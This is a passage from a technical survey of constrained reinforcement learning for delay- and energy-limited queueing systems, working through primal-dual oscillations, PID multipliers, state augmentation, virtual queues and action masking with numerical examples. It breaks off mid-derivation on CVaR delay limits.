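Independent randomness matters less in some large systems because it averages out. In the first section's example, two devices with separate coins collided in a quarter of all steps, so the average excess was 25% of the server's capacity. With 1,000 such devices and a capacity of 500 tasks per step, the number of tasks usually stays within about 16 of its mean, and the average excess is about 1.3% of capacity. A shared schedule could still eliminate this excess, but the improvement would be small.

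Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, build on this kind of averaging. They assume $N$ identical agents, each affected by the others only through the share of agents in each state and the share taking each action. In an infinite population, these shares evolve without randomness. They solve the problem for one representative agent in such a population, then give the resulting policy to all $N$ real agents.

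A policy that just meets the limit in the infinite population could break it in the real one. Mondal and colleagues therefore tighten the limit by the largest possible difference between the two costs. If each agent has $|X|$ states and $|U|$ actions, this difference is of order

$$e_N=\frac{\sqrt{|X|}+\sqrt{|U|}}{\sqrt N}.$$

For large enough $N$, an exact solution of the tightened problem meets the original limit, and by the theorem its loss of reward is also of order $e_N$. If the other agents' actions don't directly affect rewards, costs or transitions, the error improves to $\sqrt{|X|}/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as many agents. For a device with up to 100 waiting tasks, $\sqrt{|X|}$ is about 10, so even with 10,000 devices the improved rate is about 0.1 before multiplying by the theorem's constants. The learning algorithm needs on the order of $e_N^{-6}$ samples to reach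 this accuracy, and that number grows as $N^3$.

Simulated firms chose when to invest in product quality, under a limit on discounted investment rather than on delay. The gap between the rewards of the finite and infinite populations shrank as the number of firms grew, and investment stayed below the limit.

These results cover only discounted costs, and Mondal and colleagues leave long-run averages to future work. Their condition on the discount factor makes that extension difficult. Let $L_P$ measure how strongly the population affects an agent's next state, and $L_Q$ how strongly an agent's policy responds to the population. The theorem requires

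$$\gamma\,\big(1+2L_P+L_Q(1+L_P)\big)<1 .$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, $L_P$ must be below about 0.005 even if policies ignore the population. As $\gamma$ approaches one, both $L_P$ and $L_Q$ must approach zero. But in a shared queue, the other agents' traffic strongly affects how long each task waits, so the theorem is of little use for long-run delay there.

A large population also doesn't remove the duality gap when agents need to act alike. Suppose only one step counts, the reward is the square of the share of agents that play 0, and the square of the share that plays 1 must be at least $z$. With independent choices in an infinite population, the best reward is $(1-\sqrt z)^2$, so raising $z$ from 0 to 0.01 lowers it from 1 to 0.81. A shared coin that sends every agent to action 1 with probability 0.01 would meet the same limit with a reward of 0.99. The proof of Mondal and colleagues assumes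 that a small tightening of the limit lowers the reward by a proportionally small amount, citing the single-agent result of Paternain and colleagues that the best reward is concave in the limit. This example violates that assumption because the loss near $z=0$ grows as the square root of the tightening. The loss can therefore shrink as slowly as $N^{-1/4}$ instead of $N^{-1/2}$. The guarantee that the agents meet the limit still holds, because it doesn't use concavity.

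## Why can the average over training meet the limit while the final policy breaks it?

Return to the device that can serve each task fast, in 1 slot for 3 units of energy, or slowly, in 5 slots for 1 unit. Its mean delay may be at most 2 slots, and fast service becomes the better choice once the price of delay reaches 0.5. Suppose the device learns the best policy perfectly at each price, picks fast service in a tie, and updates the price with a step size of 0.1. From a price of 0.4, training goes round in a cycle:

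| Price | Best policy | Mean delay | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Always slow | 5 | +0.3 |
| 0.7 | Always fast | 1 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | Always fast | 1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | Always fast (tie) | 1 | −0.1 |

The Lagrange multiplier then returns to 0.4. Over one cycle, delay averages exactly 2 slots and energy 2.5 units, the same as the best mix of fast and slow service, but no single policy in the cycle uses that mix. An engineer who stops training at a random moment and deploys the current policy has a one in four chance of getting the slow one, with a mean delay of 5 slots from then on. The other three policies meet the limit but use half a unit more energy per task than necessary.

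A smaller step size keeps the Lagrange multiplier closer to 0.5, but each policy is still either always slow or always fast. The policy that goes into operation may therefore break the limit even when the average of the policies produced in training meets it.

### What the average guarantees

Let $W_k$ be the mean delay of the policy at update $k$. Taking the maximum with zero can only raise the price, so

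$$\lambda_{k+1}\ge\lambda_k+\eta\,(W_k-D).$$

Adding up these inequalities for $K$ updates cancels all the intermediate prices and leaves

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(W_k-D)\le\frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

If the price stays below some bound, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and the average delay meets the limit in the long run. The device's price rises only when it is below 0.5, and by at most 0.3 per update, so it never reaches 0.8. With a starting price of zero, the average excess over the limit after 800 updates is therefore below 0.01 slots.

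The proof doesn't use the quality of the policies, so it gives no guarantee about energy. It also doesn't limit any individual $W_k$. And it requires the Lagrange multiplier to stay bounded without being capped. If the algorithm caps the multiplier, the first inequality fails whenever the cap takes effect, and the average can stay above the limit forever.

Squaring the update gives a companion bound on reward. If $B$ is the largest possible size of $W_k-D$, then

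$$\lambda_{k+1}^2\le\lambda_k^2+2\eta\lambda_k(W_k-D)+\eta^2B^2.$$

When each policy is the best one for its multiplier $\lambda_k$, its reward is at least $P(D)+\lambda_k(W_k-D)$, where $P(D)$ is the best reward under the limit. Summing both inequalities shows that the average reward falls short of $P(D)$ by at most $\eta B^2/2$, plus a term that vanishes as training continues. For the device, this bound allows a loss of 0.45 units of energy per task, but the actual loss is zero. A smaller step size tightens the bound but makes the average delay approach its limit more slowly.

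One could treat the policies from the whole training run as a mixture and deploy one drawn at random. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* points out that this requires storing every policy. As with the single-agent mixture described earlier, the constraint would also hold only in expectation over the draw. Averaging the weights of the neural networks isn't a substitute, because the resulting network generally doesn't behave like the average of the originals.

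### When overshoot pays for violation

The average comes out right because three policies with delay to spare offset one that breaks the limit. Efroni and colleagues named this error cancellation in 2020 and asked whether primal-dual methods could do well without it. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, gave the first positive answer. They distinguish two ways of totalling violations over $K$ training episodes, which for a delay limit are

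$$\text{weak: }\sum_{k=1}^{K}(W_k-D),\qquad\text{strong: }\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\,W_k-D\}.$$

Over 1,000 updates of the device's cycle, the weak total is zero and the strong total is 750 slots. If the strong total grows more slowly than $K$, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed amount $\epsilon$ must go to zero, because each such episode adds at least $\epsilon$. The same growth rate in the weak total does not guarantee this.

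Which total matters depends on where the learning happens. Violations in a simulator harm nobody, so only the final policy matters. In a live network whose operator promises only a long-run average and never stops updating the policy, episodes below the limit can legitimately cancel out episodes above it, because an average limit allows this. The strong total matters when each episode affects different users, or when someone will eventually freeze the policy.

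The method of Müller and colleagues keeps the strong total below a constant times $K^{0.93}$, which is barely sublinear. Halving the guaranteed violation per episode takes well over 10,000 times as many episodes. Ordinary primal-dual methods have a much better bound, of order $\sqrt K$, but only for the weak total. Without further assumptions, no method can avoid every violation while exploring an unknown system, because it has to try an action to learn that the action is unsafe.

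Their simulations used random problems with five states, five actions and episodes of five steps. The ordinary method kept breaking the constraint throughout, and changing its step size altered the speed of the oscillations but not their size. The new method's oscillations died out. Müller and colleagues chose its settings by experiment because the theorem's settings would have taken many more episodes to show a benefit.

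### Smoothing the policy's response

The device cycles because its best policy jumps from slow to fast at a price of 0.5. Müller and colleagues and *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* both remove the jump by adding a small reward for randomness. The reward is $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure that is largest when all actions are equally likely. The device's best share of fast tasks then changes smoothly with the price:

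$$p(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4\lambda-2)/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$, the share is exactly 75% at a multiplier of about 0.527, so a single multiplier now produces a policy that meets the limit. Starting from 0.4 with a step size of 0.02, successive policies exceed the limit by 2.93, 2.36, 0.77, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03 slots. The last policy is now the best, so the engineer can stop there. With the original step size of 0.1, however, the multiplier overshoots 0.527 every time it gets close, and delay keeps swinging above and below the limit.

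Making $\tau$ smaller brings the smoothed problem closer to the real one but makes the policy more sensitive to the price. At $\tau=0.1$, a price error of 0.01 near the solution changes the mean delay by about 0.3 slots. At $\tau=0.01$, the delay is ten times as sensitive, so the price has to be ten times as accurate and the steps correspondingly smaller. In problems with more actions, the entropy term also lowers the reward by an amount roughly proportional to $\tau$. Both methods also add the small penalty on high prices described earlier, which speeds up convergence.

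The theorems differ in how much work they require to reduce both the reward loss and the constraint violation to about $\epsilon$. The table omits logarithmic factors.

| Method | Policy updates needed | Effect of halving $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, for runs of fixed length | $\epsilon^{-10}$ | 1,024 times the work |
| *Last-Iterate Convergence*, one policy update per price update | $\epsilon^{-5}$ | 32 times |
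| The same, starting from a nearly optimal policy for the first price | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | 11 times |
| The same paper's method, solving each priced problem almost exactly | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 4 times |

A single policy update per multiplier update is enough because the Lagrange multiplier moves so little that the best policy barely changes. The previous policy is therefore a good starting point, and one update removes a fixed fraction of its error. From a good start the error shrinks even faster, and with $j$ policy updates per multiplier update the exponent becomes $2+3/2^j$, which is 2.75 for two updates. After the last multiplier update, the algorithm solves the smoothed problem once more at the final multiplier and returns the resulting policy.

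None of these guarantees covers long-run averages. Müller and colleagues' guarantee applies to runs of fixed length, and those in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* apply to discounted sums. The $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ result also extends to policies built from fixed features, but the features' error in representing values must shrink as $\epsilon^4$, so a target ten times as strict needs features 10,000 times as accurate. For more general policies, that paper cites a 2026 result by Mondal and Aggarwal with a rate of $\epsilon^{-4}$, which handles only one constraint and assumes that every direction in the network's parameters affects its behaviour. The paper's own tests used small problems that fit in a table. With settings tuned for each method, its method converged without oscillating and faster than five earlier ones. Large control tasks remain future work.

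Optimistic updates damp the cycle in a different way. They assume that the latest change in the violation will continue, and so replace $W_k-D$ in the price update with

$$(W_k-D)+(W_k-W_{k-1}).$$

The Lagrange multiplier then starts falling before delay has dropped to its limit. ReLOAD, a 2023 method of this kind, has a proof that its last policy converges, but not how fast. According to Müller and colleagues, the proof covers an idealised version whose updates nobody can compute efficiently.

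### Treating the price as a controller

If optimistic updates start from zero and the multiplier never hits zero afterwards, their extra terms add up to $\eta$ times the latest violation. The multiplier is then a running total of past violations plus a term for the present one. Engineers call this proportional-integral control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) build on it in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, starting from the observation that the ordinary multiplier update is purely integral control, which tends to oscillate.

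The device shows why. Suppose it adjusts its share $p$ of fast tasks gradually, at a rate equal to the slope of its priced reward, while the price integrates the violation with strength $K_I$:

$$\dot p=4\lambda-2,\qquad \dot\lambda=K_I(3-4p).$$

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

$$\ddot p=-16K_I\,(p-0.75).$$

This is the equation of a pendulum without friction. The share of fast tasks swings around 75% forever, and the price peaks a quarter of a cycle after the delay does, just as the delay falls through its limit. The device therefore keeps speeding up when it should stop. Adding a proportional term $K_P(W-D)$ to the price changes the equation to

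$$\ddot p=-16K_I\,(p-0.75)-16K_P\,\dot p .$$

The new term damps the swings, so the device settles at the 75% mix. A term for the rate of change of delay, with strength $K_D$, completes the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). Without the proportional term, it would slow the device's swings but not damp them. The integral term is still needed because, with only the proportional term at $K_P=1$, the price could be 0.5 only if delay stayed 0.5 slots over the limit.

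*CSPO* (2026) writes the rule for separate updates, with $\Delta_k=W_k-D$, as

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big\{0,\;K_P\Delta_k+K_I\sum_{t\le k}\Delta_t+K_D\max\{0,\Delta_k-\Delta_{k-1}\}\Big\}.$$

The derivative term counts only increases in delay, so it never lowers the multiplier $\lambda$. The method also divides the whole objective, including the delay penalty, by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the policy's learning steps too large. For example, when $\lambda = 9$, reward has a weight of 0.1 and delay has 0.9.

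If the Lagrange multiplier stays bounded, the sum of past violations can't grow indefinitely, so the average delay over training still meets its limit. The evidence that the final policy meets the limit is weaker. Stooke and colleagues show that the proportional term adds damping in a continuous-time model, but leave a rigorous analysis and the choice of coefficients to future work. Damping also requires a policy that can settle on a mix of slow and fast, because a device that jumps between always slow and always fast will keep jumping under any controller.

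In their experiments with simulated robots, the PID price greatly reduced oscillations and violations. Later comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers, even after much tuning. For a simulated car that had to reach goals safely, the mean safety cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the 99th percentile was 83 with PID and 64 without. *LOCU* (2026) tested a PID method on a task with several constraints coupled through one policy, and only a narrow range of coefficients gave fairly stable results. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) gives the idea a stronger theoretical basis by showing that its own proportional-integral update, unlike Stooke and colleagues' controller, includes momentum methods, a standard family of optimisers, as special cases.

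### Keeping the price running after deployment

The device's cycle serves tasks well. If it handles one task slowly and the next three fast, and repeats this forever, every run averages 2 slots at the lowest possible energy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore keep updating the Lagrange multiplier during operation instead of trying to stop the cycle.

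They illustrate the need for this with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in a hallway. From a room it can stay or return to the hallway, and from the hallway it must enter one of the rooms. Choosing between the two available moves at random is optimal. But if the multipliers for both rooms are below 1, the agent's best response is to be in the hallway half the time. If either multiplier is above 1, its best response is to stay forever in the room with the higher one. The optimal policy is a best response only when both multipliers are exactly 1, but then so is every other policy, so even the correct multipliers don't determine what the agent should do.

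Their method treats the price as part of the state, so the policy becomes $\pi(a\mid s,\lambda)$:

```
training (no price updates):
    draw many states s and prices λ
    learn π(a | s, λ) on the reward r − λ (c − D)

operation (no further learning):
    repeat forever:
        act for T₀ steps with π(a | s, λ)
        λ = max(0, λ + η (average cost over those steps − D))
```

Except for the floor at zero, the Lagrange multiplier is now proportional to the total by which the device has exceeded its delay limit so far. Once that total is high enough, the policy switches to fast service. The floor prevents the device from building up an unlimited surplus during easy periods to offset later delays.

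Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average meets every limit with probability one, not only in expectation over runs. The expected reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best. They assume Slater's condition, bounded costs, and a policy that is optimal for every value of the Lagrange multipliers. They also assume that the average cost measured over each block of $T_0$ steps is an unbiased estimate of the policy's true long-run cost.

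The assumption about measurement is the difficult one for queues, because a device that switches from slow to fast service may still have a backlog, so its delay in the next block partly reflects the old policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues have a version of the theorem that replaces this assumption with a suitable choice of $T_0$. But long blocks also lengthen the bad periods. If the two-action device updates its multiplier only every 1,000 tasks, it serves 1,000 tasks in a row at the slow speed. Even a perfect long-run guarantee allows this, so the single-run budgets studied in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) need additional tools.

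Learning in advance how to respond to every price also avoids a delay in adapting. In the hallway example, an ordinary primal-dual method needed about 8,000 updates to switch policies after a price passed 1. The price and the accumulated shortfall both kept rising in the meantime. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

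The operator never gets a finished policy, however, because the device has to measure its delay and update the multiplier for as long as it operates. If the monitor fails while the multiplier is 0.4, the device serves every task slowly from then on. Training is also harder, because one network has to learn the best policy for a whole range of multipliers. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues accept these drawbacks, so each agent's policy in their consensus method takes the multiplier as an input.

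Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, put the running violation itself into the state, for true long-run averages. Let $z$ be the total excess so far. Each step earns the reward

$$r(s,a)+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z'),$$

where $z'$ is the total after the step. The function $\Phi$ is zero for negative totals, then rises as a quadratic and finally as a straight line. Its slope acts as the price, growing with the accumulated excess up to a maximum. Summed over a run, the extra terms cancel except for the last, so the agent earns its ordinary reward minus $\Phi$ of the final total.

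The policy of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues treats the current penalty for delay as permanent, whereas the agent of Yu and colleagues can plan for the fact that slow service now will raise that penalty later. Yu and colleagues' formulation also helps with the proofs because its reward function never changes. Each update to an ordinary multiplier changes the reward and therefore the estimated value of every state, which weakens the proofs for methods that must learn how the system behaves. After $T$ steps of Yu and colleagues' method, both the total loss of reward and the total violation are of order $\sqrt T$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for the best earlier methods that were fast enough to run in this general setting. Over a million steps, the average violation is of order 0.001, ignoring constants.

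The guarantee covers small systems with known rewards and costs and a known margin in Slater's condition. The computation grows as $T^{5/2}$. Violations can still cancel because $z$ can become negative, so a long period of fast service can offset an equally large excess in the device's delay later.

### Several prices at once

With several agents, the telescoping proof still works for each agent separately because it uses only that agent's own measured delay. The delay meets its limit on average if the agent's Lagrange multiplier stays bounded, but whether it does depends on the other agents. In the shared queue described earlier, an agent that sends 7 tasks a second keeps both agents' delays over the limit, so the other agent's multiplier grows without bound whatever that agent does.

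Agents that all respond to the same congestion can also make a stable update unstable. Suppose several devices share a server and the delay is 8 milliseconds over the limit. Each device raises its own price and sends fewer tasks, which removes 4 milliseconds of delay. One device would halve the excess at every update, and two would eliminate it in one update. Four devices remove 16 milliseconds, so the delay falls to 8 below the limit. They then all lower their prices and send more tasks, and the delay returns to 8 above. With five devices, the swings grow from 8 to 12 to 18 milliseconds, until a price reaches zero or the queue empties. The step size would have appeared safe in a test with one device. Dividing it by the number of devices restores stability, but that number changes whenever a device joins.

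Sharing one price doesn't prevent this, and it can synchronise the agents. Suppose ten identical devices may together offload an average of one task per step, and each either offloads a task or doesn't, depending on the shared price. They all offload in the same step, the price jumps, and none offloads for the next nine steps. The average meets the limit, but every task arrives at the server with nine others. If the devices offloaded independently at the same rate, each task would arrive with an average of 0.9 others.

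Smoothing is also less reliable, because it needs a single best policy that changes gradually with the price. In the previous section's example, a sender and receiver had to pick the same channel without a shared coin. At equal prices, both using the first channel is as good as both using the second. A small entropy reward makes each agent deviate occasionally, but the two best joint policies are still equally good and far apart, so a slight change in the prices still makes the agents switch from one to the other.

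*Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024) uses such jumps to divide work. Each agent acts on its own state and on multipliers that keep changing in operation, as in the area-covering method of the previous section. A task's multiplier rises while the task is neglected, so the agents alternate between tasks as the multipliers oscillate.

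The agents exchange these multipliers, so no agent needs to see another's state. Agorio and colleagues prove that the long-run requirements hold, and the requirements also held in their simulation. However, the simulation constrained coverage and had no queue in which one agent's choices could lengthen another's wait.

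## Can a long-run guarantee be made to hold within a single run?

If a device updates its penalty on delay only after long blocks of tasks, it can serve a whole block slowly and still meet its limit on long-run average delay. Network engineers often update the penalty at every time slot instead, using a counter called a virtual queue.

### A counter that works as a price

A virtual queue is a running count of how far a budget has been overspent. For a delay limit $D$, it uses the charge derived earlier from Little's law. If $q_t$ is the backlog in slot $t$ and $n_t$ the number of tasks accepted, the virtual queue $X_t$ follows

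$$X_{t+1}=\max\{0,\;X_t+q_t-D\,n_t\}.$$

This queue is a number in memory and holds no actual tasks. If the delay limit is 2 slots, the backlog is 5 tasks and one new task arrives, the number rises from 3 to 6.

Neely (2014), in *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization*, describes the standard way to act on such a counter. In each slot, the controller observes whatever is random, such as the quality of a wireless channel. Let $e_t$ be the energy an action uses and $g_t$ the amount by which it overspends the budget. The controller chooses the action that minimises

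$$V e_t+X_t\,g_t,$$

where $V$ is a positive constant, and then updates the queue. It doesn't need to know the probabilities of the random events. The method's name, drift-plus-penalty, refers to the two things it trades off. The penalty is the energy, and the drift is the change in $\tfrac12X_t^2$, which measures how far the queue is from empty. Squaring the queue's update gives

$$\tfrac12X_{t+1}^2-\tfrac12X_t^2\le\tfrac12g_t^2+X_t\,g_t,$$

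so a small value of $X_tg_t$ keeps the queue from growing much.

Dividing the controller's objective by $V$ turns it into $e_t+(X_t/V)\,g_t$, which is the energy plus a priced violation. The multiplier is therefore $\lambda_t=X_t/V$, and it changes by

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\Big\{0,\;\lambda_t+\frac1V\,g_t\Big\}.$$

This is the usual dual update with a step size of $1/V$, applied in every slot to that slot's own cost.

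The device with fast and slow service illustrates the equivalence. With $V=10$, it chooses fast service whenever the virtual queue is at least 5, which corresponds to the critical price of 0.5. If the queue starts at zero, the device serves two tasks slowly and two fast, then repeats a cycle of one slow task and three fast ones. The device in the previous section had the same cycle because its step size was 0.1, which equals $1/V$.

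### What a small queue guarantees

The telescoping sum that bounded the average violation over training also works slot by slot. If the virtual queue starts at zero and the device has accepted $A_T$ tasks by slot $T$, then

$$\frac{1}{A_T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}q_t\;\le\;D+\frac{X_T}{A_T}.$$

The left-hand side is the average time that accepted tasks have spent in the system so far. If the virtual queue is at 500 after 10,000 tasks, this average exceeds the limit by at most 0.05 slots. The queue can keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

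This bound follows from arithmetic on a single run, without any expectation. Proving that the queue stays small is harder. Neely's 2014 analysis shows that with $V=1/\epsilon$, expected averages come within about $\epsilon$ of both the limits and the best cost after roughly $1/\epsilon^2$ slots, so halving the error takes four times as long. Earlier proofs needed Slater's condition, but this one needs only an optimal multiplier to exist. It can therefore also cover an average that must equal a target exactly, which no policy can satisfy with room to spare.

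Even a proof about the expected queue guarantees more than a proof about expected delay, because a virtual queue can't be negative, so a good run can't offset a bad one. The device described earlier, stuck with a mean delay of either 5 or 35 milliseconds under a limit of 20, meets the limit in expectation. But in half of all runs its virtual queue grows by an average of 15 per task, so the expected queue grows in proportion to time and reveals the violation. Neely (2010), in *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization*, proves that the guarantees on cost and backlog hold in single runs with probability 1. The main extra condition is that the changes in a queue from one slot to the next have bounded fourth moments, which makes very large changes rare. *A Probabilistic Sample Path Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty Algorithm* (2015) studies how long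 a single run needs to get close to the target with high probability.

A virtual queue with a fixed upper bound gives a stronger guarantee than the long-run average does, because it rules out the ever-longer bad stretches that the average permits. The telescoping sum can start at any slot, so the total excess over any stretch is at most the queue's value at the end of that stretch. In the example with $V=10$, the queue never exceeds 7, so any 100 consecutive tasks have a mean delay of at most 2.07 slots.

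The constant $V$ controls how much the device violates the constraint in the short term to save energy. The previous section's bound on the energy loss, $\eta B^2/2$, becomes $B^2/(2V)$, so a larger $V$ brings energy use closer to the best possible. But the queue can then grow in proportion to $V$. With $V=100$, the device serves its first 17 tasks slowly, and its queue reaches 52.

A single queue can also track a limit for a whole system. *Cloud-Edge Collaborative Large Models for Robust Photovoltaic Power Forecasting* (2026) averages the latency of $N$ sites in each slot and adds the excess over the limit to one queue. This average weights every site equally, so it matches the mean over all requests only if every site sends the same number of requests.

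### Why a delay queue needs planning

Choosing the best action for the current slot works if that action doesn't affect later slots. It fails for a real backlog because the backlog $q_t$ is already fixed when the device chooses its speed in slot $t$. Faster service uses more energy without reducing that slot's delay penalty, so a device that considered only the current slot would never choose it, however high the virtual queue rose.

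Neely and Supittayapornpong therefore choose a policy for a whole frame of slots. They keep the Lagrange multiplier at its value from the start of the frame and minimise the expected total of dropped packets and delay weighted by that multiplier. A frame ends at random, with a small fixed probability in each slot, and the system then drops every packet left in the delay-limited queues. These forced drops waste some packets but give each frame the same starting state. The computation grows exponentially with the number of delay-limited queues, so the method suits systems with about five or fewer of them, though it can handle many other queues.

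In the simulation, one queue could hold ten packets and had to keep its average backlog at or below 1.5. With $V=100$, it dropped about 24% of arriving packets and had an average backlog of 0.96. With $V=10{,}000$, it dropped about 14% and had an average backlog of 1.499, just under the limit. The system stayed within the limit partly by dropping packets, which would be unacceptable if every task had to finish.

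Reinforcement learning can do this planning without a model of the system. The agents receive the reward minus a weighted delay penalty and observe the virtual queue as part of their state. If the queue also changes during training, they can learn that incurring delay now will raise the penalty's weight later, which the policies of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not learn.

### Queues and multipliers in a simulated mobile network

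Jeong and colleagues compared virtual queues with ordinary multipliers in a simulated mobile network. Their budgets cover energy and handovers, not delay. A handover moves a user from one base station to another and can briefly interrupt service. The network had 3 base stations and 20 users, and each run lasted 10,000 slots. In every run, each station could be on in at most 60% of slots, and each user could make at most 149 handovers.

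Users request a station, and each station serves one of the users who requested it or switches off. A handover therefore counts against a user's budget only if a station serves that user. Jeong and colleagues tried three reward designs that balance speed and fairness, combining each once with multipliers and once with virtual queues. The multipliers stayed fixed during a training run and changed afterwards according to the total budget overrun. The virtual queues started every run at zero and changed in every slot. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds and evaluated each trained policy on five more.

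The queue methods trained for 10 runs, compared with 70 for most multiplier methods and 30 for one. One queue policy came close to its final performance after a single run. The sevenfold difference probably overstates the queue methods' advantage, because multiplier training continued until the multipliers had almost stopped changing, although the energy multipliers had settled after about 25 to 30 runs. The queue count also excludes the work of finding a good scale for the constraint weights those methods use.

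For two of the reward designs, the kind of price made no statistically significant difference to service quality. With the third, the queue price did much worse because the reward's large penalty for leaving users unserved outweighed it. Clear differences also appeared when budgets were tighter or runs shorter. The table shows the share of slots in which no station was on, for a reward that favours steady service within each 1,000-slot window.

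| Setting | Queue price | Queue price multiplied by 8 | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9.0% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Stations on in at most 50% of slots | 17.2% | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Runs of 2,000 slots | 16.4% | 8.3% | 5.4% |

Rescaling the price removed most of the queues' disadvantage in the harder settings. In the default setting, queues with the rescaled price also had a significantly better service score than multipliers. Rescaling by a factor of 16 brought little further improvement and left some energy unused. Jeong and colleagues suggest factors of 4 to 8, but only for the conditions they tested.

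The comparison also shows that a whole-run average can hide an interruption. A simple rule that always served the strongest signals used up its energy early and left the network without an active station for 40% of the run. It still scored $-23.3$ when judged on each user's average data rate over the whole run, about as well as several learned methods. When the researchers scored each 1,000-slot window separately, the rule's score fell to $-70.9$, while all but one of the learned methods scored between $-30$ and $-23$.

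### Why the price arrives late

Jeong and colleagues explain the outages with a model of one station. Suppose the station gains a reward of $G$ in every slot it is on, uses one unit of energy, and has an allowance of $\eta$ units per slot. A controller that looks only at the current slot keeps the station on until the queue price reaches $G$. The queue grows by $1-\eta$ per slot, so with the price multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, this takes about

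$$t^*=\frac{G}{\alpha(1-\eta)}\ \text{slots}.$$

A station that never switches off uses up its energy budget for a run of $T$ slots after $\eta T$ slots. With $G=600$, $\eta=0.6$ and $\alpha=1$, the Lagrange multiplier takes 1,500 slots to build up. In a run of 10,000 slots, the budget lasts 6,000, so the multiplier takes effect before the budget runs out. In a run of 2,000 slots, the budget runs out after 1,200, before the multiplier has built up, and the station has to stay off for the last 800. With $\alpha=8$, the multiplier builds up in only 188 slots.

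A greedy controller with queue prices but no learning failed in much this way, leaving the network without an active station in 38% of slots. Trained agents did better because they could respond to the rising queue before its price forced them to. Jeong and colleagues also bound the expected energy use up to slot $\tau$. In units of one active slot's energy, it exceeds its proportional share by at most

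$$\sqrt{2(\epsilon_Z+C)(\tau+1)},$$

where $C$ is about one half and $\epsilon_Z$ measures how much a station goes on overspending while its queue is already high. Halfway through a default run, the estimated excess allowed by this bound was about 18% of the share with the original price and 5% with a price eight times as high. These figures depend on values of $\epsilon_Z$ measured in simulation, since the researchers assume rather than prove that it stays bounded.

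Multipliers avoid the build-up because their learned values apply from the first slot, but they can't adjust to what happens during a run. In one comparison, agents with multipliers exceeded their allowed handover rate for the first 8,000 slots, while agents with queues stayed close to it after about 1,000.

A delay limit has the same start-up problem. The 17 slow tasks at the start of the example with $V=100$ don't matter over an endless run, but they would matter in a run of 50 tasks. The device could avoid them by starting the virtual queue at 50, its value at the critical price. The total excess is then at most the queue's final value minus 50, which in this example is never more than 2 slots.

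### Blocking actions that would break a budget

Jeong and colleagues obtained all these results with a safeguard called action masking, which removes any action that would break a budget. A station must switch off once it has too little energy left for another slot. A user with no handovers left may request only the station that served them last. This provably keeps both budgets from becoming negative, because a station can never use more energy than it has left and a user can never make more handovers than remain. The researchers switched masking off during training so that agents could learn from violations.

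When they also switched it off in evaluation, at least 96% of runs under every learned method broke an energy or handover budget. A run counts towards this figure if it exceeds any of the network's 23 budgets, even slightly. If each budget were broken independently in 13% of runs, about 96% of runs would break at least one. The result shows that neither kind of price was enough to ensure that a single run stayed within every budget, but it doesn't show that the agents overspent heavily.

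Masking can protect a spending budget because there is always an action that spends nothing. But usually no action stops a waiting task's delay from growing. Suppose the limit on mean delay is 2 slots, and ten tasks arrive at once at a server that finishes one per slot. The tasks take 1, 2, and so on up to 10 slots, for a total of 55, which is 35 over the allowance of 20. To make up the excess, the server must later finish at least 35 tasks in one slot each. If the burst comes near the end of the run, the server won't have enough time. When such bursts can arrive randomly at any moment, no mask can guarantee the limit in every finite run.

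A mask could still make violations rarer by forcing the fastest service whenever the device has fallen behind. The guarantee is possible if arrivals have a known maximum that the server can always handle in time, or if the device may refuse tasks. Refusal protects the delay of accepted tasks by turning others away, much as Jeong and colleagues' mask protected the energy budget by reducing service. On a shared server, masking one agent's actions isn't enough either, because other agents' tasks can still lengthen its queue.

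### Limiting the slowest tasks

Many users care less about the mean delay than about how often tasks are very late, and how late they are. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, examine what the usual multi-agent penalty enforces. With discounted rewards, it limits only a weighted average of the constraint cost. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps have about 63% of the weight. The average is little guide to how likely or severe the worst violations are.

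Tabas and colleagues keep the algorithm and change the penalty. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event. When that event is a late task, the penalty is 1 for each late task, as in the first section, minus the allowed share $\delta$ of late tasks. It treats a slightly late task the same as an extremely late one.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, does capture severity. For delay, it is the mean delay of the slowest tasks, such as the slowest 10%. Let $Y$ be a task's delay and $\beta$ the share of tasks outside this slowest group. Choose a threshold $\alpha$ (unrelated to the price factor above) and charge each task for its delay beyond that threshold. Then

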